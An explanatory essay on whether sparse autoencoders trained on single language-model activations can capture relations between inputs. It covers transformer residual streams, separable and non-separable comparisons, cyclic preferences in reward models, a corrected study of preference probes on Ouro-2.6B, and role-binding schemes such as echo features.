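# Can sparse dictionaries of single activations represent relations between inputs?

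## What does a sparse dictionary decompose, and what would count as a relation between inputs?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that decomposes the internal states of a larger one. As a language model processes text, it produces a long vector of numbers for each word or piece of a word. An SAE rewrites one such vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then check which texts activate an entry and name it. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) lists entries that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, to sycophantic phrases and to Hebrew script. SAEs are now a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that field, also describes a series of systematic failures.

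Some properties, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, can belong to a single text. Others are relations between two things, such as whether two words match, whether one number is larger than another, or which of two answers is better. It is not obvious where a dictionary of single vectors would represent these relations. Much depends on where the language model combines information about the two things, and explaining that requires describing some of how the model works.

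### One vector per position

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes up a numbered position. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps one running vector for each position, the residual stream. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It starts out as an embedding, which encodes the token at that position and nothing about its neighbors. Each layer then adds to it in two steps:

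h′ = h + Attention(h and the streams at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Because every layer adds its output to what was there before, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have written, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) spelled out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one position. (Researchers also train SAEs on the separate outputs of attention layers and MLPs.)

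The MLP (multilayer perceptron) applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately, so it can combine only what that position's stream already contains. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions. *Sightline* (2026) bases its method for tracing data through language models on this fact. Hybrid models are an exception, since their state-space layers also carry information along the text. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the point with a model that has no layers. It can predict the next token only from the current one, which is enough to predict "Obama" after "Barack" but little else.

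An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head scores the available positions by taking the dot product of a query vector from the receiving position and a key vector from each sending position. These scores determine how much the head copies from each position. Other weights determine what it copies.

Two restrictions on how information moves between positions matter for relations. In the decoder-only models that most of this research studies, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so no activation can contain information from later text. Depth is the second restriction. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, a head in layer 3 can draw only on what the streams at earlier positions hold by layer 3, not on what later layers add to them.

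### Activations as sums of directions

Trying to interpret an activation one entry or neuron at a time mostly fails. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), which set off much of the work on SAEs, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Researchers therefore look for directions instead. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a property by adding a multiple of a fixed vector to the activation, so an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such vectors. The superposition hypothesis adds that there are far more of these directions than the activation has entries. They can't all be at right angles, but they can be nearly so, and the overlap causes little interference as long as only a few are in use at once. Neither hypothesis is proven.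 Barez and colleagues treat the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. It has known exceptions, such as models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions.

An SAE puts this picture to work. Let x be an activation with d entries, and let the SAE have n latents, with n usually several times d or more. Its encoder turns x into a list z of n strengths, and its decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation x̂:

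z = g(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here E is a learned matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and each dᵢ is the direction that latent i writes, normally of length one. The directions together are the dictionary. The function g switches most latents off, and SAEs differ mainly in how it does so. ReLU sets negative values to zero. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and keeps a value unchanged if it exceeds it. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The original SAEs use ReLU and minimize, on average over a great many activations,

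‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The squared distance favors accurate reconstruction, and the penalty, weighted by λ, favors few, small strengths. TopK needs no penalty because k sets the sparsity directly. Bricken and colleagues decomposed an MLP layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 latents. A year later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

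In a toy example, activations have two entries, there are no offsets, and three latents have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions, so each latent's raw score is a dot product. The activation (3, 4) gives scores of 3, 4 and 5. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the last, z = (0, 0, 5), and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect copy from one latent. JumpReLU with every threshold at 4.5 gives the same result. A plain ReLU would leave all three latents on and overshoot to (6, 8), so training would have to change the encoder until the first two latents were off. Even then, the penalty would shrink the third latent's strength. With only that latent active, the loss is (5 − z₃)² + λz₃, which is smallest at z₃ = 5 − λ/2. For λ = 1 the strength is 4.5 instead of 5, a shrinkage that JumpReLU and TopK avoid.

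If the same SAE receives the opposite activation, (−3, −4), all three scores are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero and the SAE returns (0, 0). (TopK alone would keep the least negative score, but Gao and colleagues add a ReLU in their code to prevent this.) To represent (−3, −4), the dictionary needs a fourth latent with direction (−0.6, −0.8).

Latent strengths are usually non-negative, so a property with two opposite ends tends to take up two latents. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders from a single optimization scheme and show that each one rules out negative strengths. Their own variant keeps the strengths with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative, and one of its latents is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. They report better reconstruction than TopK and JumpReLU across four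 language models. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), however, allowing negative strengths cut the error by 30 to 40 percent on synthetic data but raised it on activations from both real models tested, possibly because of differences in training. The large public collections of SAEs, for the Gemma and Llama models, use JumpReLU and TopK, so in these "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better" would most likely be two separate latents.

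The encoder also receives only one vector at a time. In the toy case, the third latent has strength 5 on (3, 4) whatever activations come before or after it. An SAE can still reflect context, because attention has already brought context into the vector. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured how much of this carries over from token to token in two small language models. After a latent switched on, activations at later positions stayed more aligned with its direction than average, and this effect faded more slowly in real documents than in text spliced together from sentences of different documents. Past latent strengths also helped to reconstruct later activations, but a standard SAE has no access to them beyond what the current vector contains.

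### Latents, features and neighboring tools

A latent is a unit of the SAE, while a feature is a property that the network represents. (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead call the learned units features in *Circuit Tracing*.) The two do not always match, so the dictionary may not be an accurate list of the network's features. A latent for words that start with S may stay off on "short" because a more specific latent for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that a badly chosen number of active latents makes the SAE learn latents that do not match the network's features. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent switches on for everything on one side of a flat boundary, and Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs with such latents miss concepts that no flat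 boundary separates from the rest. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are made of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

A probe is a small classifier trained on labeled activations to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is positive. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use causal interventions, in which they change an activation, for instance by patching in the corresponding one from another run, and measure how the output changes.

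A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its latents describe a step of computation rather than a state. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced transcoders as a way to trace circuits in language models. Ameisen and colleagues extended the method so that a latent in one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers.

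Crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) presented in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, take in more than one activation. The encoder adds up contributions from several layers, or from two different models, and produces one shared list of strengths. In the usual set-up, though, all those activations belong to the same token of the same text, so a crosscoder can relate two views of one input but not two separate inputs.

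### Three places for a relation

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia and gets two answers, "Canberra" and "Sydney". The answers disagree, and the first is better than the second. These are two relations between the answers, and there are three places to look for them.

One place a relation can be is inside a single activation. Suppose a judge, a language model choosing between answers, gets a prompt with the question, then "Canberra", then "Sydney", then a request for a verdict. By the last position, attention can have brought information about both answers into the same residual stream, where an MLP can combine it. If the model then writes a direction there that represents "the answers disagree", the relation is a property of one vector. This is the only one of the three places that an SAE can reach by construction. It can find the relation there only if the model has computed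 it and stored it in a form the encoder can detect, and only if the SAE is applied at a suitable layer. The position matters too. The activation at "Canberra" cannot contain the disagreement, because "Sydney" comes later in the prompt.

The relation may also exist only between two positions in the same run. When an attention head at "Sydney" computes its score for "Canberra", the score depends on both activations but is stored in neither. An SAE can decompose either activation, but its latents don't give a score for the pair. If the head's output depends on how well the two positions match, a later activation may carry the result, and an SAE could find it there. But a head can also use a match only to decide where to copy from. The residual stream then receives the copied content and perhaps no record of the match.

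Ameisen and colleagues found this gap in their own method, which holds attention patterns fixed and accounts for the information that moved between positions but not for why the model moved it. When a model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had very little influence in the graph their method produced. They guess that the word acts mainly by affecting where the model attends, which the graph leaves out.

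Finally, the model may never process the two answers together. A grader often scores answers one at a time, with the question and "Canberra" in one run and the question and "Sydney" in another. No activation in either run depends on both answers. If the second answer were also "Canberra", every activation and latent strength in the first run would stay the same. So no latent there can distinguish agreement from disagreement, however large or well trained the dictionary is.

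The analyst has both runs and can still compare them. One latent might be strongly active on one answer and inactive on the other, or the difference between the two activations might point in an informative direction. Sometimes that will be enough, since some comparisons only require subtracting one score from another. But the analyst makes this comparison, and finding a difference is not evidence that the model compared the answers. A dictionary could learn such differences directly only if it were trained on pairs of activations or their differences instead of single activations.

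## When is a comparison more than two separate scores?

One common way to look for a comparison in a language model is to run it on two texts separately, subtract one activation from the other and train a linear probe on the result. Suppose two answers have activations a and b. The probe learns a vector w and prefers the first answer whenever w·(a − b) is positive. But this amounts to giving each answer a score and subtracting:

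w·(a − b) = w·a − w·b

The probe gives an answer the same score whichever answer it is compared with. If w·a is 2.1 and w·b is 1.4, the first answer scores higher by 0.7, and it would still score 2.1 in a comparison with any other answer. A list of scores for single answers would therefore be exactly as accurate as the probe, so the probe's success can't show that the model represents a comparison.

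A comparison is separable if it works by scoring each item on its own and subtracting one score from the other. "Larger than" is the simplest case. Each number is its own score, and x is larger than y exactly when x − y is positive. "Older than" and "heavier than" work the same way. A dictionary of single activations can support a separable comparison without a latent for the comparison itself. It only needs latents whose strengths track the score, and the analyst can do the subtraction.

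Two common variations on the probe still score each answer separately. One takes both activations side by side, with separate weights u and v, and computes u·a + v·b. The other adds a constant offset c, which gives w·a − w·b + c. A positive offset favors the first answer regardless of what either answer contains. If the better answer always comes first in the data, a probe with w = 0 and c = 1 is right every time.

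### Same or different

Other relations are not separable, and the standard example needs only two bits, x and y. Suppose that some function f scores x, some function g scores y, and the total f(x) + g(y) is above a threshold t when the bits are the same and below it when they differ. (Subtracting scores is the case where g is minus f.) Then all four of these must hold:

f(0) + g(0) > t

f(1) + g(1) > t

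f(0) + g(1) < t

f(1) + g(0) < t

Adding the top two lines gives f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1) > 2t. Adding the bottom two gives the same sum, but less than 2t. These can't both be true, so no such f and g exist.

The proof holds however complicated f and g are, so a huge network that scores each item separately fails just as a linear probe does. The result also covers words, names and answers, because any test for matching has to handle at least two possible values.

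A probe on differences can't separate matched from mismatched pairs with a single cutoff. The matched pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have a difference of 0, which lies between the mismatched pairs' differences of −1 and 1. A probe without an offset has an even more basic problem, because swapping the items changes the sign of its output but not whether they match.

Separate scores lack a nonlinear step after the two items are combined. For bits x and y, the absolute difference |x − y| is such a step, giving 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The product (2x − 1)(2y − 1) is another, giving 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Without such a step, two activations can together contain enough information to tell whether the items match, and a dictionary can decompose both correctly, even though neither activation represents whether they match.

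### Preferences that go in circles

"Better than" looks more like "larger than", because it reverses when the items trade places. But separate scores also force a preference to be transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors, so a score s would have to satisfy

s(paper) > s(rock) > s(scissors) > s(paper)

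which is impossible. Put another way, the three winning margins always add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. An offset can hide the problem. With c added to each margin the total is 3c, and all three can be positive as long as the winner always comes first. With the loser first, all three margins should be negative, yet they too add up to 3c. Only a test in both orders exposes the contradiction.

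Groups of people can have circular preferences even when no individual does. Suppose three people rank three replies as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle. Reward models, which guide the training of chatbots, learn from human comparisons to give each reply a single score. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a reward model can represent a majority's preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. They also proved that with at least three labelers, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of replies grows. The second proof assumes that a labeler could hold any possible ranking, which overstates the chance of a cycle when some replies are plainly wrong.

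A preference can also be partly circular. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem from game theory. The theorem splits any preference strength that changes sign when the two items are swapped, in exactly one way, into a difference of scores and a cyclic remainder that averages to zero over all opponents. For example, suppose A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by 1. Each item's score is its average margin over all three items, counting zero against itself, which gives 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. These scores predict that A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 2. The remainder is a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 1. The scores predict the right winner in every pair but the wrong margin.

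To capture the remainder, Huang and colleagues give each reply a short vector as well as a score, and multiply the vectors of two replies together. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proves that products of this kind can represent any pattern of preferences in which swapping the two replies reverses the preference. Rock-paper-scissors needs only two dimensions. Suppose rock, paper and scissors sit on a circle at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the margin is the sine of the difference between the first item's angle and the second's. Each winner is 120 degrees ahead of its loser, so every winning margin is about 0.87. As with matching bits, each item has its own description, but subtracting scores is not enough to compare them.

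The cyclic part improved accuracy only slightly in Huang and colleagues' tests on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Accuracy rose from 55.93 to 57.63 percent with one base model and from 70.10 to 70.95 percent with a larger one. These gains don't cleanly measure the effect of cycles, because most of the benchmark involves picking the best of four replies, which a plain ranking can do. The theory also requires the vectors to average to zero, and they did not, so they may have captured some ordinary ranking.

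Neural networks can learn a ranking and exceptions to it together. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, analyzed a simplified network whose output for items j and k is

rⱼ − rₖ + tⱼₖ

where r is a score for each item and t is a term for the specific pair. A network with only r must get some pairs in a cycle wrong. With only t, it is a lookup table that knows nothing about new pairs. The authors then fine-tuned small language models on made-up sports results and poker hands in which one exception broke the ranking. The models usually generalized within the parts of the ranking that had no exception, but many were unreliable on the pairs in the cycle itself.

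Language models' own choices seem close to separable. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between pairs of outcomes in four domains, such as countries and policies. A single ranking fitted to each model and domain predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9 percent. Activations also contain scores that predict choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), linear probes given the activation for one outcome at a time explained larger models' pairwise choices nearly as well as freely fitted scores did. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to choices between tasks, with probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. A dictionary of single activations could therefore capture much of what these models prefer, though high average accuracy does not rule out some cyclic preferences.

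### How a network learns an order

A network that learns only comparisons may not develop a score for each item. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) tested this on small transformers. Each network trained on 10, 15 or 20 items with a hidden order. In training, it saw two neighboring items at a time, in either order, and had to predict which ranked higher. It was then tested on all the other pairs. With 15 items, there were 28 ordered pairs for training and 182 for testing. A network that only memorized the training pairs would have no basis for answering the rest.

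The networks had one layer, two attention heads and about 50,000 parameters. Each item's embedding had 32 numbers, or 64 for the longest order. Training ran for up to 50,000 steps with weight decay, which continually shrinks a network's weights. The networks learned the training pairs almost at once. Accuracy on distant pairs rose later, as the embeddings moved toward a line in rank order. For 15 items, an item's position along the embeddings' main axis had a correlation of 0.96 with its true rank.

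The networks were also more confident when comparing items that were further apart in the order. Humans and other animals show the same pattern, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect. We would expect this pattern if the networks subtracted positions on a line. If they instead worked through the chain of neighbors one step at a time, distant pairs should be harder.

Singh also proved that weight decay favors this arrangement. Suppose the network reads its answer from one direction, so that an item's score is its position along that direction, and suppose neighbors must differ by at least some margin γ. Any part of an embedding that points elsewhere makes it longer without helping, so the shortest embeddings all lie on the line. Making them as short as possible then means packing them closely around zero, with every gap exactly γ. Counting the N items from 0, item i gets the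 score

sᵢ = γ(i − (N − 1)/2)

For five items and a margin of 1, the scores are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Consistent with this, networks trained without weight decay never formed a line.

In the trained networks, the items at the two ends spread out further than the formula predicts. Singh attributes this to each end item appearing in only one neighboring pair, while the others appear in two. But the minimization already accounts for this and still gives equal gaps, so the cause must be something the proof leaves out.

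The line in Singh's experiment was temporary. Both the line and the accuracy on distant pairs got worse with more training, and Singh took the main measurements at the step where that accuracy was highest. Singh didn't alter the embeddings to test whether the network uses the line. The proof doesn't settle that either, because it assumes that the network reads a single score per item.

Singh found weaker signs of the same structure in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary language model. Singh ran each item on its own and compared its rank with its position along the main axes of the activations. The correlation was about 0.81 for the digits 0 to 9 and 0.41 for the months. Months should fit a line poorly because December comes right before January, but with only twelve items, a correlation of 0.41 could also be chance. The directions for digits, months and size words were nearly orthogonal, which gives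 no reason to expect one general latent for "higher in the order".

A network may not arrange items along a line if it has to get their order from the prompt. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained small transformers to order seven images. When the order stayed fixed throughout training, the networks could compare distant pairs, and their activations arranged pairs by distance in the order. When the order changed with every prompt, and the prompt listed the neighboring pairs with their answers, the networks learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer. They did no better than chance on unlisted pairs unless one item was at an end of the order. A network that also trained on distant pairs did learn to infer their order. A network that only copies answers from listed pairs doesn't need a score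 for each item, so searching for such scores would miss how it makes comparisons.

Both mechanisms can exist in one model. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, erased the direction that encodes rank from the activations of Qwen3-32B. The model got worse at comparing the populations of US states from memory, but not at reasoning step by step from an order given in the prompt. Switching off 32 attention heads that read the prompt had the opposite effect. These results are causal evidence, which Singh's experiment did not provide, that a model uses its line of ranks. They are also evidence that the model has another way to compare.

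When both items are in the same prompt, the model may also compute the result of a separable comparison and store it. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of two two-digit numbers. The model represents the size of each number along one direction. An attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second, where the activation becomes, in the part that matters,

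v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, f₁ and f₂ turn them into strengths, and v₁ and v₂ are the two directions. A linear probe can already identify the larger number at this stage, since the sum has one term for each number. Some MLP neurons then compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in the next layer combine these partial results, so that a single direction encodes which number is larger.

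Hindupur and colleagues confirmed the account by changing activations along these directions, which changed the model's answers as expected. In one kind of test, they copied activations from a run with 60 and 10 into a run with 3 and 10. The model then answered 3, not 60, so the copied activations encoded that the first number was the answer, not the value of that number. An SAE at the right layer and position might therefore find latents for the result of the comparison as well as for the size of each number.

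Reading the result of a comparison directly from a model's activations can be more accurate than estimating each input separately and subtracting. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They trained one probe to estimate each number's size from that number's own activation. Comparing the two estimates was no better than guessing when the numbers were within about 15 percent of each other. Another probe read the answer from the activation at the last token of the prompt, where the model has seen both numbers. It generally did better, and much better in four of the seven models. "Larger than" is still separable, because it depends only on the size of each number, so the separate estimates may have failed only because they were noisy.

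### A study of human preference and its corrections

Jan Kirin's study of human preference shows how easily a comparison of two separate scores can be mistaken for a relation between the inputs. In April 2026, the first version of *Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States* reported that a language model stores human preference mainly as a relation between replies, and hardly at all as a property of each reply. An erratum followed in July, and the third version, from November 2026, withdraws the evidence for this claim. Copies of the first version with the old numbers still circulate.

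The model is Ouro-2.6B, a looped transformer that passes its activations through the same layers four times. Kirin left the model unchanged and trained small networks to read its activations. The data came from HH-RLHF, a collection of paired conversations that differ only in the final reply, with each pair labeled to show which reply a person preferred. Ouro processed each conversation in a separate run.

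The first of three kinds of reader was a linear probe that received the difference between the activations for two replies and predicted which one people preferred. The second, also a linear probe, received one reply at a time and predicted whether it was the preferred or rejected one of its pair. The third, called the evaluator, was a nonlinear network with about 5 million parameters that received both replies.

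| Reader | Version 1 | Version 3 | Main error in version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, both replies | 95.2% | 64.7% | The preferred reply always came first in the test |
| Linear probe on differences | 84.5% | 61.5% | Mirror images of training examples were in the test |
| Linear probe on single replies | 21.75% | 54.9% | Partners of test replies were in the training data |

Guessing would give 50 percent in every row, and the values for the linear probes are from the last of the four loops. Single replies seemed to predict preference worse than guessing, while differences between replies predicted it well. Version 1 therefore argued that preference had to be in the relation between replies.

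This wouldn't have followed even if the numbers had been right, because a linear probe on differences only subtracts one score from another. It is also unfair to compare accuracy on pairs with accuracy on single replies. Suppose a difficult conversation lowers the scores of both its replies, to −4 for the preferred one and −5 for the rejected one. A probe that labels every reply scoring below zero as rejected mislabels the preferred one, yet the same scores rank the pair correctly. In version 3, Kirin used the single-reply probe to rank the same pairs. On the last loop, the single-reply probe came within 0.7 points of the probe on differences, a gap that could be chance. With all four loops, the gap was 1.3 points.

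The 95.2 percent should also have looked suspicious. According to version 1, annotators disagree on 25 to 30 percent of such pairs, and reward models trained in full on this dataset reach 72 to 75 percent. Version 1 suggested that the score was higher because the evaluator measured how consistent Ouro was with its own values, but Kirin has since withdrawn that explanation. Flaws in the tests caused the high score, and version 3 describes a control for each flaw.

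Scoring a pair of replies in both orders can reveal a bias toward one position. The evaluator gives a score s(first, second), which is positive when it favors the first reply. It had learned to add an offset in favor of whichever reply came first. The preferred reply always came first in the test, so the offset inflated the measured accuracy. In Kirin's rerun, the evaluator was right on 94.9 percent of pairs with the preferred reply first and 19.2 percent with it second.

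To remove the offset, Kirin scored every pair in both orders. If c is the preferred reply and r the rejected one, the order-independent score is

½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

The average offset was 1.26. Suppose the evaluator's judgment of the content favors the wrong reply by 0.5. With the preferred reply first, the score is −0.5 + 1.26 = 0.76, which is positive and counts as correct. With the preferred reply second, the score is 0.5 + 1.26 = 1.76. The order-independent score is half the difference, (0.76 − 1.76) / 2 = −0.5, which correctly counts the pair as an error.

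Version 1 looked at both orders but relied on the correlation between the two sets of scores. This was −0.94, which seemed to show that the evaluator reversed its judgment when the replies were swapped. A constant offset does not affect a correlation, so this check could not detect it. Version 1 also reported that accuracy peaked at 95.2 percent after the second pass through the training data and fell to 62.4 percent by the fifth. This change came from the offset, which rose and then fell. The order-independent accuracy barely changed, from 63.7 percent after the first pass to 65.3 percent after the fifth. Language models that act as judges can have a similar bias toward one position.

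For the probe on differences, Kirin had turned each pair into two examples: the difference Δ between the preferred and the rejected reply, and −Δ with the opposite label. A random split then put many examples in the training set and their negatives in the test set. Because w·(−Δ) = −(w·Δ), a probe that classifies Δ correctly also classifies −Δ correctly, so it can do well on the test by memorizing pairs, without learning anything about preference in general. Splitting by pair prevents this by keeping both examples in the same set.

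Using both Δ and −Δ is fine, and *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that do so. The leak occurs when one is in the training set and the other is in the held-out set.

The same mistake had the opposite effect on the single-reply probe. For 74 percent of the test replies, the other reply from the same pair was in the training data. The two replies share a whole conversation, so their activations are similar, but they have opposite labels. The probe learned to recognize the conversation and tended to give the test reply its partner's label, which was always wrong. Its accuracy therefore fell to 21.75 percent, far below chance, and version 1 treated this result as its key evidence. Kirin fixes this by assigning whole pairs to either training or testing, then checking that no pair appears in both.

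A comparison needs the text that differs between the inputs. The July erratum fixed the leak, but its 56.5 percent accuracy for the probe on differences was too low. The probes used only the first 384 tokens of each conversation, and the two replies come at the end. This truncation made the inputs identical in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs, and another 34 pairs had identical full texts. In all 649 pairs the difference between activations was exactly zero, so the probe's score was also zero, and the test marked it wrong because only positive scores counted as correct.

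These automatic errors explain the whole shortfall. The probe was right on 61.5 percent of the 7,351 pairs whose inputs did differ. With half credit for each tie, as for a coin flip, its accuracy over all 8,000 pairs is 60.6 percent. Version 3 keeps the end of each conversation instead of the beginning, counts identical inputs and gives ties half credit. The new probe on all four loops also reaches 60.6 percent. (The 61.5 percent in the table is a separate result, from the last loop alone.)

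With the errors fixed, Kirin ran a fairer test of whether it helps to read two replies together. One small nonlinear network scored each reply separately, and another received both. Both networks used the same compressed activations, and Kirin set the procedure before training either one. The pair network was right on 65.6 percent of pairs and the per-reply network on 64.9 percent. The 95 percent interval for this 0.7-point lead runs from 0.0 to 1.4, so the pair network may have no real advantage. In one of two secondary comparisons, the pair network did 0.3 points worse, and in the other the difference was 0.0 points.

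Replacing the linear probe with a nonlinear score for each reply gained about 4 points, and reading the replies together added at most a little more. The test covered only one family of small networks, and the best settings were at the edge of the range that Kirin tried, so reading the replies together might help more in other networks. Separate pairs are also poorly suited to detecting circular preferences, because that requires people to compare at least three replies to the same prompt.

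Even a clear win for the pair network would not have shown that Ouro compares replies, because Ouro processed each reply in a separate run and only Kirin's networks received both. Testing whether Ouro itself represents one reply as better than another would require putting both replies in the same prompt.

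## How could a relation be stored in a single activation?

When a prompt contains two items, attention can bring information about both to one position. The activation there must then encode which item is which, and a plain sum of directions can't do that. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) illustrates this with a duck perched on a capybara. If the activation is the duck direction plus the capybara direction, it is the same when the capybara is perched on the duck, because x + y = y + x.

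Wattenberg and Viégas survey ways a network could keep such roles apart and ask what a dictionary trained on the resulting vectors would contain. They call their arguments conjectural, but later experiments are relevant to several of them.

### Separate directions for each role

One remedy is to transform the items before adding them:

r = Ax + By

Here A and B are fixed matrices, one for each role. Swapping x and y now changes the result. If A and B are random rotations, the directions for one role are nearly orthogonal to those for the other, so we can still recover each item with a dot product. Interference is somewhat higher than before because the same space now holds twice as many directions.

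An attention head does something similar when it multiplies the stream at the sending position by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the stream at the receiving position. The match is inexact because a single head's matrix passes on only part of the stream, and its output may overlap with directions already in use.

To see what a dictionary would return, take the simpler form z = x + Ay. Suppose there are m concepts with directions v₁ to vₘ, and each concept appears in x with probability 1/m and, independently, in y with probability 1/m. Then

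z = (a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ) + (b₁Av₁ + … + bₘAvₘ)

where aᵢ is 1 if concept i is in x, bᵢ is 1 if it is in y, and both are otherwise 0. Because A is random, the vectors Avᵢ are nearly orthogonal to the original directions. So z is a sparse sum of 2m directions, and a good SAE will find all 2m. Each concept gets two latents, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. A list of three items would give three latents per concept.

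For example, let duck be (1, 0, 0, 0) and capybara (0, 1, 0, 0), and let A swap the first two entries with the last two. With x on top, a duck on a capybara is (1, 0, 0, 1), and a capybara on a duck is (0, 1, 1, 0). The dictionary has latents for duck above, capybara above, duck below and capybara below. It has no latent for "on top of", and an analyst who doesn't know A can't tell from the dictionary that the two duck latents are related.

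This form of storage also limits what one latent can detect. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent with encoder direction e activates when e·x + e·Ay exceeds a threshold. Because this only adds a score for x to a score for y, it can't distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones in general. One latent could detect a duck in both places, but detecting "the same animal twice" would require a different latent for each animal, unless an MLP had already computed the match and written the result along its own direction.

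Echo features could also mislead anyone who uses a dictionary to change a model's behavior. Suppose the direction v represents a toxic current token, and a layer adds information about the previous token to each position, so that Av represents a toxic previous token. A probe trained on the activations at harmless final words might learn only Av. Subtracting Av might have little effect if the model's next word depends mainly on v.

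### Multiplying the items

A network could instead multiply the two vectors. The outer product r = xyᵀ is a grid that holds every entry of x times every entry of y. Swapping the items flips the grid along its diagonal, and multiplying the grid by y gives back x, scaled by the squared length of y. But the grid has n² entries, almost 17 million for activations with 4,096, so a network would have to compress it with some projection π. If x and y are sums of concepts as before, the result is

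r = the sum over all i and j of aᵢbⱼ π(vᵢvⱼᵀ)

which has a direction for every ordered pair of concepts. With 10,000 concepts, the additive scheme needs 20,000 directions and this one needs 100 million.

A dictionary trained on such vectors would have many latents for combinations. Wattenberg and Viégas see a hint of this in the dictionary by Bricken and colleagues, which has one latent for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. Many other combinations would be too rare for an SAE to learn, so "inspiring" and "architecture" might each get a latent while "inspiring architecture" does not. Wattenberg and Viégas use the term "dark matter" for information that is in the activations but that the dictionary misses.

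Products make it easier to read whether two items match. If each item is a single animal, the diagonal entries of the uncompressed grid add up to 1 when the animals are the same and 0 when they differ, so one direction is enough to detect any match. An SAE would probably still learn a latent for each pair of animals, because then only one latent has to be active per example.

Evidence that real networks use products is mixed. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a largely negative study of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and more positive results for recurrent networks. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) presents evidence that looks stronger, but its products pair words with a short list of roles. Multiplying a word's vector by a fixed role vector and then applying a linear map is the same as applying one matrix per role, so these products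 are equivalent to the additive scheme.

Zhang and McCoy used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They fitted this scheme to the activations of three language models and three models that turn a sentence into a single vector. From the fit they calculated the weights of an SAE with one latent for each word in each role, so "actor" as subject and "actor" as object have separate latents, as the echo argument predicts. On average, these SAEs reproduced 96 percent of the variance in the activations. In 95 to 100 percent of comparisons, their latents were stronger when the right word was in the right role than when it wasn't. For ordinary TopK SAEs, trained without being given the roles, the range was 73 to 98 percent.

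So trained dictionaries recover much of this structure, at least for sentences built from one template. Because the fit uses the same word vectors in every role, it also links the echoes, which a dictionary alone does not do.

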